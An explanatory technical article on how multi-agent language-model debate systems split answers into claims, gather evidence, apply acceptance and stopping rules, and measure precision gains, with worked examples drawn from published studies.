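# Filtering and verification stages in multi-agent debate systems for factual accuracy

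## What do the filtering and verification stages of a multi-agent debate do?

Multi-agent debate is a family of methods in which several instances of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, examine one another's statements before the system gives its answer. Researchers use it mostly to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce statements that read well but are false or have no source. The filtering or verification stage determines which statements the system keeps.

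The unit it works on is the claim: a sentence or a candidate answer that is either true or false, or that a given text either supports or fails to support. All the claims that enter the stage make up the pool. A critic is an agent that examines another agent's claim and may dispute it. The judge is whatever rules on the claim, and it can be a person, a language model or a few lines of code. (Papers also use adjudicator, moderator, arbiter and verifier for the same part.)

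### Two designs that share a name

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the older design in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check. In this zero-sum game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal assumes that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

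Their everyday example is choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, in which each agent attacks the other's last statement, rather than a full list of considerations about either place.

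A mathematical version shows why this could work even when the judge is much weaker than the agents. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some bound, too many for the judge to count, and Bob disputes her total. Alice must then state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and Bob points to it. Repeated halving narrows the dispute to a single number, which the judge can test. With perfect play, debates of this kind can settle every problem in the complexity class PSPACE, while a judge who checks answers directly can settle only those in NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly.

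Ordinary factual claims don't split this neatly, and Irving and colleagues called their central hypothesis an empirical matter. In their one experiment, a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit went from 59.4% to 88.9% accuracy when competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. They proposed debate as a way to train agents, which could then answer questions without debating. Running a debate on each new question to check the answer is a later use of the idea.

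The second design has no judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave several copies of the same model one question, showed each copy the others' answers, asked for an updated answer, and repeated the process. One problem asks for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy first answered 225 and another answered 595, which is correct. After reading the second copy's solution, the first changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

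When three copies debated for two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic rose to 81.8%, from 67.0% for a single copy. The score on short biographies of computer scientists rose from 66.0 to 73.8, since the copies tended to drop or change facts they disagreed on. Du and colleagues scored the biographies by asking ChatGPT whether they agreed with known facts about each person, so the score could miss invented facts beyond those. They also reported that the copies sometimes converged on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

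Both papers introduced their designs, but neither shows what current systems can achieve. Du and colleagues ran most of their tests on a version of GPT-3.5, and in 2018 no language model could debate competently. The distinction between the two designs still matters for reading newer results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explicitly distinguishes debate before a judge from round-robin discussion that ends in a vote. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) describes the voting version as the standard method, in which agents answer independently, see one another's answers and arguments, revise, and decide by majority.

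Many systems combine decisions by the agents with decisions by a judge. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), which checks factual claims, agents with different search tools debate, and a judge rules only if they still disagree after the last round. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), the agents check their earlier answers against those of their peers, and a judge only breaks tied votes. Readers can therefore infer little about who made the final decision from the word "debate" in a title.

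### One answer on its way through

Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, illustrate their system with a short generated answer about China's largest ethnic minority. It breaks into four claims:

1. The Zhuang are the largest minority.
2. According to the latest statistics, their population exceeds 18 million.
3. They live mainly in Guangxi, as well as in provinces such as Yunnan.
4. They have a long history and a rich culture, with brocade and folk songs among its products.

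The second is wrong, because the latest figure is above 19 million.

In MAD-Fact, a "clerk" agent splits the text into claims and leaves out whatever nobody could check, such as advice or opinion. Three evaluator agents, in roles such as scientist, news author or critic, then discuss each claim over two rounds and can search the web. For the population claim, a critic would look up the current figure and dispute the sentence. A defender could reasonably reply that a population above 19 million also exceeds 18 million. The judge must then decide whether the sentence gives a lower bound or reports the latest statistic. Ning and colleagues label it false, which fits the second reading. Given that label, a filter would drop the claim and keep the other three.

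In MAD-Fact, the judge takes the evaluators' majority verdict, and the system turns the verdicts into a score for the whole answer but does not edit it. *CLAIR-Fin* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) goes on to produce an edited answer, in this case to questions about the annual report of Bangladesh's central bank. It splits each question into at most eight claims and gathers evidence for each from prose, tables and charts. Claims with strong evidence skip the debate. For the rest, one agent drafts and defends a sentence while another attacks it, for instance for confusing two fiscal years, and a serious attack forces a new draft. A judge then checks whether the evidence entails the sentence. Sentences that pass go into the answer with citations. If a claim fails, the system abstains on it, noting in the answer that the evidence does not settle it. If nothing passes, the system declines to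 answer, as it did on 5.4% of 500 questions.

The judge at the end of such a chain can be very simple. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) studied a panel, which is a group of judges whose verdicts are combined by a rule. The panel's skeptic, advocate and domain expert all ran on the same model, and a fixed list of conditions turned their votes into a verdict. The condition a claim must meet to stay is called the acceptance rule, and a majority vote is only one option.

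### Dropping, rewriting, choosing

A filter can only remove claims. If it removes the population claim, the answer gives no figure for the Zhuang population. Correction would replace 18 million with 19 million, which is more useful when it works, but it can also introduce new errors.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured how often rewriting introduces new errors in a system without debate. One model answered cardiology questions from memory, a second checked each claim against the guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology, and the system rewrote the claims that failed. The procedure reduced genuine errors in the final answers to 1.7%, but the rewriting had introduced 35% of the errors that remained. A pure filter cannot add false claims, because it only removes claims.

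Real systems don't always separate deletion from repair. CLAIR-Fin redrafts a challenged sentence and then filters the result. The biographies in Du and colleagues' study improved through an unknown mix of the two.

Choosing one final answer is another separate task. On the treasure-chest problem, the agents must settle on a single number, and the natural measure is how often that number is right. A filter judges each candidate answer separately, so it may accept two of them or none. A method that gets better at choosing does not necessarily get better at filtering, and much of the debate literature reports only improvements in choosing.

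### True, or only supported

Many filters test whether a claim is grounded, meaning that it follows from the evidence supplied, rather than whether it is true. Ji's panel does this, and Ji counts a claim as not grounded if the evidence contradicts it or doesn't address it.

A claim can be grounded in the evidence and still be false if the evidence is wrong or outdated. Suppose the judge's only source is an old yearbook that gives the current Zhuang population as 18 million, when the latest figure is 19 million. Even a flawless groundedness filter would keep the false claim that the latest figure is 18 million and drop the true claim that it is 19 million, because the yearbook supports only the first.

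Masimov and colleagues manually reviewed 606 rulings in which their checker had judged that a claim contradicted the guidelines, and found that 37 were mismatches between guideline versions. Faria and colleagues warn that a passing verdict in CLAIR-Fin "signals grounding, not external factual correctness".

Hospital records can present the opposite case, where the evidence doesn't mention a claim at all. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) separates factual hallucinations, which contradict established knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which contradict the source documents, and its system looks only for the second kind. The system uses several agents but no debate, and it compares discharge summaries with the patient's own record. If a summary mentions an appendectomy that isn't in the record, the system flags it. The flag will usually be correct, but if the record is incomplete,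 the operation may well have taken place.

### Counting what a filter gets right

Take a pool of 100 claims of which 70 are true. The share of true claims before filtering, 70% in this case, is the base rate. Suppose the filter sorts the pool like this:

| | Kept | Dropped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| False claims | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Precision is the share of kept claims that are true, which here is 63 of 72, or 87.5%. Before filtering, 70% of the claims were true, so the filter raised that share by 17.5 percentage points. Recall is the share of the pool's true claims that the filter keeps, which here is 63 of 70, or 90%.

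The filter makes two kinds of error. It keeps nine false claims (false acceptances) and drops seven true ones (false rejections). The false-acceptance rate measures how well the filter catches false claims. It is the share of all false claims in the pool that the filter keeps, which is 9 of 30, or 30%. People easily confuse this with the share of kept claims that are false, which is 9 of 72, or 12.5%. This second rate is how often a claim in the output is false, and it depends on the base rate of false claims in the pool as well as on the filter.

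If we measure groundedness instead of truth, the arithmetic stays the same, but 87.5% precision then means that the evidence supports 87.5% of the kept claims, and some of those supported claims may be false.

### Two meanings of "positive"

Precision and recall come from classification, where they always refer to one class that the researcher has labelled "positive". In the example above, the positive class is the true claims. *VeRA* (2026), which tests debate on candidate answers to reasoning problems, likewise treats correct answers as positive, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the system accepts. Elasky and colleagues do the same for code and logic puzzles.

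Work on hallucination detection often reverses the labels, treating hallucinated cases as positive. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) and *Delulu* (2026) both do this. *Delulu* tests whether single models, without debate, can spot invented content in code completions. A false positive in *Delulu* is a good completion that the judge rejects, which *VeRA* calls a false negative.

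The switch changes every headline number for the 100 claims, even though the filter stays the same. Precision becomes the share of dropped claims that are false, which is 21 of 28, or 75%. Recall becomes the share of false claims that the filter drops, which is 21 of 30, or 70%.

Subtracting recall in this second sense from 100% gives the false-acceptance rate. *Delulu* reports recalls between 0.716 and 0.938, so its judges accept roughly 6% to 28% of the hallucinated completions. A detector's precision describes only the claims it rejects, so readers also need the other counts to work out the quality of the claims it keeps.

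Precision can be much higher for the claims a system accepts than for those it rejects. Ning and colleagues report results for MAD-Fact on 631 factual claims, of which 472 are true. Precision was 0.94 with true claims as the positive class but 0.55 with false claims as the positive class, so nearly half of the claims the system rejected were true. Masimov and colleagues found the same pattern in cardiology. Only 44.7% to 50.6% of the claims their checker flagged were real hallucinations, depending on how the system retrieved its evidence. But from a blind expert review of 100 accepted claims, they estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong.

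## How are claims prepared, and by what rules does the judge keep or drop them?

Most filtering stages follow the same order. A component splits the answer into claims and attaches evidence to each. The system selects the claims that need debate, a critic attacks them, and a defender replies. A judge then decides whether to keep or drop each one, and a stopping rule determines whether another round follows. Early mistakes are the hardest to repair because the judge can only rule on the claims it receives.

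### Splitting an answer into claims

A claim has to make sense on its own. The answer about the Zhuang in the previous section contains the sentence "They live mainly in Guangxi". A judge that receives only that sentence has to guess or abstain, because the sentence doesn't identify "they". The splitter should have written "The Zhuang live mainly in Guangxi".

Claims can also be too large. Suppose the splitter leaves "The Zhuang are the largest minority, and the latest figure for their population is 18 million" in one piece. The first half is true and the second is false, but the judge can give only one verdict, so it must either drop both halves or keep both.

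Lost qualifiers are harder to notice, because the claim still reads well. Suppose a contract for the sale of a shop says that for two years the seller shall not open a competing shop within 50 miles. The splitter records this as "The seller may not open a competing shop for two years." A judge who asks whether the contract contains a two-year ban will accept the claim, while one who asks whether the ban applies everywhere will reject it. Both have read the contract correctly, and more debate won't settle their disagreement until someone restores "within 50 miles" to the claim.

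Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) give a similar example in *LegalHalluLens*, a non-compete clause that has lost its "within 50 miles". They measured how often models get the content of clauses wrong, using 510 commercial contracts that experts had annotated for 41 types of clause, such as liability caps and audit rights. Four models, working without debate, had to say whether each type was present and extract the text. A separate model then compared each extract with the experts' version. The results therefore concern whether the contract supports the models' answers.

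Even when a model had correctly found a clause, the extract failed this comparison 50.9% to 56.5% of the time. The failure rate was 64.8% to 74.3% for numbers and obligations, but only 29.0% to 35.1% for dates and durations. A date is usually a single value that a model can copy, whereas an obligation has a verb such as "shall" or "may", conditions that trigger it, exceptions, and limits of scope, and the extract fails if any of these is missing. Scope errors made up 62% to 71% of the failures. The grader was strict and nobody checked its labels against a lawyer's, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain, but numbers and obligations had the highest failure rates in all four models.

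Models with the same error rate can also make opposite kinds of errors. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B both got about 52% of these extracts wrong, but GPT-5.2 tended to add conditions that the contract didn't contain (21.0% of its errors), while Qwen3-32B tended to leave conditions out (23.7%). A critic that looks only for invented material would miss the omissions.

The fixed list of 41 types has one advantage over free splitting, which is that every contract produces 41 claims, including claims such as "this contract has no liability cap". A splitter that works through the sentences of an answer never produces a claim about something the answer omits.

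### Finding evidence

A contract is usually short enough for a model to read in full. Most factual claims don't come with such a document, so the system has to search for evidence. A single search before the debate can miss evidence that the debate later turns out to need.

*Tool-MAD* searches again in every round. One agent queries a collection of Wikipedia articles, the other queries the live web, and each query returns three documents. In the first round, both agents write their queries from the claim alone. In later rounds, each agent sees the other's last answer and can rewrite its query before searching. If one agent has found an old yearbook on the Zhuang and its opponent cites a newer census, the first agent can search for the census. Each answer ends with a label for the claim: supported, refuted, or not enough evidence to decide.

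The tests used four fact-checking datasets, with 200 claims from each. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played every role, the average accuracy was:

| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 47.0% |
| MAD, a debate without search | 52.9% |
| MADKE, a debate with one search beforehand | 68.0% |
| *Tool-MAD* | 71.0% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from having documents at all. The last three percentage points are uncertain, because MADKE's score lies inside or on the edge of *Tool-MAD*'s 95% confidence interval on each of the four datasets. With Llama-3.3-70B, *Tool-MAD*'s lead over MADKE was much larger (74.0% against 56.5%), but MADKE was a weak baseline there because it scored slightly below the model alone (58.4%).

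Rewriting the queries added at most 2.5 points on any dataset. Giving the two agents different sources helped more. On FEVEROUS, whose claims come from Wikipedia, two agents with the same tool reached 60.5%, while a pair with different sources reached 71.5%. These figures are accuracies over all three labels, so they don't measure the precision of the claims that a filter would keep.

### Choosing which claims to debate

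Debating every claim takes a lot of computation. CLAIR-Fin, the system for questions about a central bank's report, lets claims with strong evidence skip the debate. *CSMAD* (Gupta, Verma and colleagues, 2026) instead checks for inconsistency in the model's own verdicts.

For each claim, a language model writes a counter-claim. For example, it might counter "Chairs with cotton seats are durable" with "Chairs with cotton seats wear and tear fast". One agent rules on the claim and another rules on the counter-claim. If one says true and the other says false, the verdicts are consistent and the agents don't debate. If both say true or both say false, they exchange their reasons and rule again, for up to two rounds.

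This only works if the counter-claim contradicts the claim, so the language model writes two candidates, a natural sentence and a flat negation. The system then checks the natural sentence with an entailment model, a small classifier that labels whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. If the classifier finds a contradiction, the system uses the natural sentence. Otherwise, it uses the negation.

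Gupta and colleagues checked 300 cases by hand. The natural sentence was a correct contradiction in 78.0% of them, and in 63.2% of claims with precise numbers. After the check and the fallback, 95.6% were correct. Using negations every time produced worse verdicts, though it would be simpler. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that they rewrote as statements, negations alone scored 79.2, unchecked natural sentences 82.5, and the combination 84.3.

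These scores are macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall for one class into a single number, and macro-F1 averages it over the true and false classes. The main results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

| Method | BoolQ | SciFact (scientific claims) |
|---|---|---|
| One model rechecking itself | 75.2 | 68.5 |
| CFMAD, a debate with assigned positions | 82.3 | 75.6 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 84.3 | 77.6 |

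The lead over the best competitor is two points on each dataset, reported without confidence intervals. The third test used 5,481 claims about products in an online shop, 23.1% of them false. Because of company policy, the researchers could publish only differences from the self-checking model. For false claims, recall was higher by 12.7 and precision by 3.9, presumably in percentage points. The dataset is somewhat easier than real product text, because it includes a claim only if at least two of three human annotators agreed that it was true or that it was false.

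The method has a logical gap because the entailment model tests whether two sentences can both be true, but not whether both can be false. If a chair has average durability, for example, both sentences about cotton seats are false. Rejecting both can therefore be correct, but the debate that follows may persuade one of the agents to drop its rejection.

A shared misconception is a bigger problem. If the model wrongly believes that cotton seats are durable, one agent will accept the claim, the other will reject the counter-claim, and the pair will look settled. It is also unclear whether a judge reviews such pairs. According to the method description, every pair goes to a final judge, but according to the results, the agents settled 68% of cases without one. If the agents do settle cases themselves, the system accepts some false claims that no critic has examined.

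### Challenge and reply

A general instruction to find mistakes leaves it to the critic to think of the right questions. Yadav and Gurugubelli wrote the questions in advance, based on the errors they had measured, and used a different set for each type of claim:

- **Numbers:** Does the contract state this exact value, or is it just a common value for this kind of clause? Is the unit right?
- **Dates and durations:** Does the contract state the period, or did the model infer it? A notice period of 30 days is not the same as one month.
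- **Obligations:** Is it "shall" or "may"? Has the extract lost a condition, an exception, or a limit of place, time or subject?
- **Names and other facts:** Does this come from the contract or from outside knowledge?

The question about geographic limits would reveal that the shop claim omits the 50 miles. The Supporter, which defends the claims, may use only exact quotations from the contract, so to defend the shop claim it would have to quote the sentence that shows the omission.

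Sometimes the extract comes from the wrong clause, which debate cannot fix. If the critic reports such an error in the first round, the system extracts the clause from the contract again, but only once. If the critic and the Supporter still disagree after two rounds, an Arbiter breaks the tie and keeps the original extract unless the evidence against it is strong. A Verifier then searches the contract independently, and a Judge reads the whole record and rules.

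### One claim under seven rules

Suppose three judges, one of them a skeptic, vote on the shop claim. The other two vote to keep it because the contract does ban the seller for two years. The skeptic votes to drop it because the ban covers only 50 miles. Whether the claim is kept depends on the acceptance rule.

| Rule | Condition for keeping a claim | Shop claim |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | More than half of the judges vote to keep it | Keep, 2 to 1 |
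| Skeptic's veto | A majority votes to keep it and the skeptic doesn't object | Drop |
| Non-refutation | No evidence contradicts it | Keep |
| Positive evidence | The evidence entails the whole claim | Drop |
| Score margin | The defender outscores the critic by a set margin | Depends on the scores |
| Separate gates | An existing finding needs the Verifier's confirmation; a new one also needs agreement in the debate | Keep |
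| Escalation | All judges vote to keep it; a split goes to a person | Ask a person |

### Refuted, supported, or neither

The contract bans shops within 50 miles and doesn't mention shops 60 miles away. Nothing in it contradicts a ban everywhere, so a rule that drops only refuted claims keeps the shop claim. A rule that requires positive evidence keeps a claim only if a passage implies all of it. That rule drops the shop claim, because a ban within 50 miles doesn't imply a ban everywhere.

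The two rules differ only on claims that the evidence doesn't settle. With *Tool-MAD*'s three labels, the positive-evidence rule would keep only claims labeled "supports", while the non-refutation rule would also keep those labeled "not enough information". CLAIR-Fin uses the stricter positive-evidence rule and abstains on claims that fail it. This rule lowers recall, especially when the judge defaults to "not enough evidence" in uncertain cases.

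### Scores and a margin

A judge can also score the two sides. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, do this for questions such as whether free will exists, where nobody can look up the answer. Their adjudicator gives the critic and the defender a logic score and an ethics score, each between 0 and 1. It then computes a total for each side:

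total = (logic weight × logic score) + (ethics weight × ethics score)

The two weights add up to 1. If the critic's total exceeds the defender's by at least a threshold, the criticism stands. If the defender leads by at least the threshold, the rebuttal stands. If the gap is smaller than the threshold, the outcome is unresolved.

Ethics isn't obviously relevant to reading a contract, so for the shop claim we can put all the weight on logic. Suppose the critic scores 0.8 and the defender 0.6. The critic's lead of 0.2 is enough to win if the threshold is 0.1, but leaves the exchange unresolved if the threshold is 0.3.

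The weights affect the outcome just as much. Suppose a moral question has the same logic scores, but the critic scores 0.4 on ethics and the defender 0.6. With a threshold of 0.1, the critic wins on logic alone and the defender wins on ethics alone. With equal weights, both total 0.6, so the judge leaves the question open.

Giovannelli and Kent saw this kind of reversal in practice. They had an "Empiricist" agent and a "Supernaturalist" agent debate free will ten times under each adjudicator setting. The Empiricist came out ahead when the adjudicator used logic alone or a balance of logic and ethics. When it used ethics alone, the Supernaturalist came out ahead, even though the arguments were similar. The experiment shows that whoever sets the weights can determine the winner, but it can't show which setting is more accurate because there is no correct answer to compare with.

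In this system, a defender that loses an exchange has to lower the strength of some part of its position, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the claim isn't deleted. An unresolved exchange adds an open question to the record. No claim can be stronger than the weakest thing it depends on, so if a definition falls from 0.8 to 0.4, every claim built on it is capped at 0.4. A factual filter could treat sources the same way, so that discrediting one document would weaken every claim that relies on it.

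### Different bars for adding and removing

Yadav and Gurugubelli make it harder to add a finding than to keep one. Their pipeline starts from an existing list that marks each type of clause as present or absent, and two gates control changes to it:

- **Addition Gate:** The system changes "absent" to "present" only if the Verifier confirms the clause and the debate ended in consensus.
- **Deletion Gate:** The system cannot change "present" to "absent" if the Verifier confirms that the clause is there.

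The shop contract contains a non-compete clause, so the Verifier confirms it and the Deletion Gate blocks its removal. The gate checks only whether the clause exists, not whether the extract still includes the 50 miles.

The results show the same split between existence and content. Across 120 contracts and 4,920 rulings, the number of reported clauses that weren't in the contract fell from 524 to 287, while the number of real clauses reported with the wrong content fell only from 642 to 641. The published counts and error rates imply that the share of reported clauses that existed rose from about 71% to about 82%. The share that existed and had the right content rose from 35.2% to 41.4%. Recall also improved slightly, as the share of real clauses that the system missed fell from 15.8% to 14.4%.

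The baseline for these figures is the same model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, without the debate. Yadav and Gurugubelli think the content errors survived because the critic and the extractor use the same model and so share its assumptions about what contracts usually contain. The pipeline reported 8.4% of absent clauses as present, against 10.7% for GPT-5.2 working alone, but it missed more of the clauses that were present (14.4% against 12.0%).

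The abstract also claims that the targeted questions and gates outperform a generically tuned debate. The experiment doesn't support this because it includes no generic debate, a comparison the authors list as further work. The experiment was also run only once. The whole pipeline beat a single extraction, but we can't tell how much the questions, the Verifier or the gates contributed. The critic and the Supporter agreed in 99.94% of cases, so the later steps probably did much of the filtering.

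### The order of the rules

Systems often check a list of rules in order and let the first one that applies decide the verdict, so changing the order can change the verdict. Ji's panel, whose skeptic has a veto, uses such a list.

Suppose the list is:

1. If the skeptic objects, drop the claim.
2. If a majority votes to keep the claim, keep it.
3. Otherwise, drop it.

The skeptic objects to the shop claim, so the system drops it at step 1. Now swap the first two steps:

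1. If a majority votes to keep the claim, keep it.
2. If the skeptic objects, drop the claim.
3. Otherwise, drop it.

The shop claim has two votes out of three, so the system keeps it at step 1 and never checks the veto. In this version, the rules give the same results as a plain majority vote, because the veto can only apply to claims without a majority, and step 3 would drop those anyway.

The phrase "skeptic with veto power" would accurately describe both systems, so readers need to know the order in which the judge applies its rules and whether it stops at the first match. If later rules overwrite earlier ones instead, the last matching rule decides the outcome.

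The same problem affects evidence checks. If a system checks for positive evidence only after a majority has accepted a claim, the check cannot remove any claims.

### Sending split verdicts to people

Under escalation, the system keeps claims that all the judges accept, drops claims that they all reject, and sends the rest to a person. This works well for the shop claim, because a lawyer who sees the disagreement will check the contract and add the 50 miles back to the claim.

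Having a person review only the rulings on which judges disagree works less well when the judges make the same mistakes. In Yadav and Gurugubelli's experiment, the judges disagreed on 0.06% of the 4,920 rulings, or about three. A lawyer who reviewed only those three would have missed almost all of the 928 remaining errors.

The system could escalate claims to the lawyer earlier, whenever the first round doesn't settle them. About 12% of the rulings went to a second round, so the lawyer would have around 595 clauses to read. Nobody has reported how many of the errors were in those clauses. Yadav and Gurugubelli recommend choosing by type of claim instead, with a person reviewing every flagged clause about numbers or obligations, whether or not the agents disagreed.

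### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is consensus. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model judge the same question and see one another's reasoning. The debate ends when all seven agree. If they still disagree after ten rounds, the majority decides.

A debate that stops when the judges agree can end on a wrong answer. On JudgeBench, where judges pick the better of two answers, most seven-judge panels had moved by the second round towards being either all right or all wrong.

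*Tool-MAD* therefore adds a quality check. The two agents must agree, and both of their answers must pass two thresholds:

- **Faithfulness above 0.7.** This is the share of statements in the answer that a model finds supported by the retrieved documents. Three out of four passes, and two out of three fails.
- **Relevance above 0.8.** A model writes several questions that the answer could be answering, and the system measures how similar they are on average to the original question.

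If the agents don't meet these conditions within three rounds, a judge decides. This can happen even when they agree, if their scores are too low. The judge sees the whole debate and each agent's average scores, and is told that higher scores mean greater reliability.

That instruction is risky because faithfulness only measures groundedness, so an agent that accurately repeats a wrong web page gets a high score. Still, correct answers had higher scores on average in the tests, and using the scores to control the debate improved accuracy on all four datasets, by up to 4.5 points.

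In the published description, the text applies the thresholds to each round separately, but the pseudocode applies them to the sum of the scores from all rounds. Under the pseudocode, two answers that each score 0.4 for faithfulness would total 0.8 and pass, although neither would pass alone. The text is probably the better version to follow when rebuilding the system.

A fixed limit on rounds takes less compute and is easier to predict. *Tool-MAD* uses three rounds because accuracy on one dataset rose until the third round and fell slightly in the fourth. Gupta and colleagues found little improvement after two rounds.

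Hu and colleagues also propose a statistical test that stops the debate once the panel's accuracy has settled down. It works on a whole batch of questions:

1. After each round, count how many of the seven judges are right on each question.
2. Fit a distribution to these counts. It is a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions, which allows for one group of panels that are mostly right and another that are mostly wrong.
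3. Use it to estimate F(x), the share of judges whose rate of correct answers is x or lower.
4. Find the largest difference between this round's F(x) and the previous round's, over all values of x. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
5. Stop when the statistic is below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

For example, suppose the estimated share of judges who are right at most half the time rises from 40% to 43%, and the two curves differ by less than that everywhere else. The statistic is then 0.03, and the round counts as stable.

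The test stopped debates after two to eight rounds and lowered accuracy by at most 1.03 points compared with running all ten. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stopped debates after four to eight rounds, and accuracy was only 0.03 to 0.61 points higher than with a fixed limit of three rounds, a difference far smaller than the statistical uncertainty. Hu and colleagues describe this as using fewer rounds, although it used more than the fixed limit did.

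The first step also requires the correct answers, which nobody has for new claims. A team could run the test on labelled examples to choose a sensible limit, but couldn't use it to decide whether to continue the debate about a particular claim. Counting votes to keep a claim, instead of correct votes, would remove the need for labels, though Hu and colleagues didn't try this.

The debate had mixed results compared with a majority vote of the same seven judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 77.75% to 81.83% on LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which answer follows an instruction better. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.80% to 74.00% on judging whether statements about sport are plausible.

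### A complete stage in pseudocode

The stage below combines several of these parts. It checks the evidence before the vote, so a majority can't overrule those checks. If the splitter drops the 50 miles from the shop claim, the contract neither contradicts nor entails the claim, so the system abstains even though two of the three judges vote to keep it. A model must do most of these checks, including the entailment check, and it can get them wrong.

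```
for each claim in split(answer):

    if the claim is unclear alone or has lost a qualifier:
        claim = extract_again(claim, answer)         # once only

    evidence = search(claim)
    if evidence clearly entails the claim:
        keep it and go to the next claim             # no debate needed

    repeat at most 3 times:
        challenge = critic(claim, evidence, questions_for(claim.type))
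        evidence  = evidence + search(claim, challenge)
        reply     = defender(claim, challenge, evidence)   # exact quotes only
        votes     = each judge's vote on (claim, evidence, challenge, reply)
        if all votes agree: stop repeating

    # the first line that applies settles the verdict
    if evidence contradicts the claim:               drop
    else if no evidence entails the whole claim:     abstain
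    else if the skeptic votes to drop:               send to a person
    else if a majority votes to keep:                keep
    else:                                            drop
```

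## How is the change in precision measured?

In the example of 100 claims, filtering raised precision from 70% to 87.5%. A short calculation separates the filter's effect from that of the base rate.

### From base rate to precision

The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the number of true claims for every false one. The pool had 70 true and 30 false claims, so its odds were 70/30, or about 2.33. The filter kept 90% of the true claims (its recall) and 30% of the false ones (its false-acceptance rate). That left 63 true and 9 false claims, so the odds rose to 7. In general:

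odds among kept claims = odds in the pool × (recall ÷ false-acceptance rate)

Here the multiplier is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so the new odds are 2.33 × 3 = 7. Precision equals the odds divided by the odds plus one, which is 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5%. Doctors use the same relation to estimate how likely a patient is to be ill after a positive test. Roldán-Nofuentes (2020), in *Compbdt*, calls the multiplier the positive likelihood ratio.

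The same filter gives very different results on other pools:

| Base rate | Odds in the pool | Odds after filtering | Precision | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 57 | 98.3% | 3.3 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 7 | 87.5% | 17.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 75.0% | 25.0 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 42.9% | 22.9 |

A precision figure can't be applied to another pool of claims without the base rate, which is the share of claims that were true before filtering. The gain in percentage points doesn't transfer either, because it has to be small when almost every claim is already true. A system with 98% precision may have a worse filter than one with 75% if more of its claims were true to begin with.

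Lowering the false-acceptance rate can raise the multiplier much more than improving recall can. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase the multiplier only from 3 to 3.3, while halving the false-acceptance rate would double it to 6. If only 20% of the claims in the pool are true, 95% precision requires a multiplier of 76. With 90% recall, the filter could then accept no more than about 1.2% of the false claims.

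*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends comparing judges by their error rates on each class, because these don't depend on the mix of true and false claims. But error rates still vary with how hard the claims are. Ji's published accuracies imply a multiplier of about 13 on VitaminC, a set of Wikipedia claims with subtle edits, but only about 1.7 on RAGTruth, which tests answers generated from retrieved documents. Both multipliers concern groundedness, and they count an abstention on an ungrounded claim as an acceptance. The multiplier therefore needs to be measured again for each new kind of claim.

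Some evaluations have no labels and report only the share of claims that the judge accepted. This share is neither the precision nor the base rate. It mixes correct and false acceptances:

share accepted = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-acceptance rate

In the example, the judge accepts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72% of the claims. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyse a judge with the same error rates in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It accepts more claims than are true when the base rate is below 75%, and fewer when the base rate is above 75%. At a base rate of 20%, it would accept 42% of the pool.

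If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can also be solved for the base rate, which here is (72% − 30%) ÷ (90% − 30%) = 70%. The error rates must be estimated from human-labelled claims, and a small labelled set makes the result very uncertain. By Lee and colleagues' formula, with 100 true and 100 false labelled claims, the 70% estimate would be uncertain by about eight percentage points in either direction, no matter how many unlabelled claims the judge evaluates.

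The correction fails if the judge almost never objects. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, describes this case. When a judge flags nothing, its verdicts put no limit on the true error rate, and only independent labels can provide one.

### Three meanings of "before"

If a single judge rules on the same 100 claims and keeps 66 true ones and 15 false ones, its precision is 66 ÷ 81, or 81.5%. The debate's 87.5% is then a gain of 17.5 points over the unfiltered pool but only 6 points over the single judge.

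| Baseline | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The unfiltered pool | How much the whole stage cleans up the claims, including anything one judge could have done alone |
| The output of a single judge | How much the debate adds to a simpler filter |
| The same system with the stage removed | How much this particular system depends on the stage |

Baselines can differ greatly in precision. In *VeRA*, debate reached 92.5% precision on candidate answers to reasoning problems, compared with 55.1% for a single judge and about 30% for the unfiltered pool.

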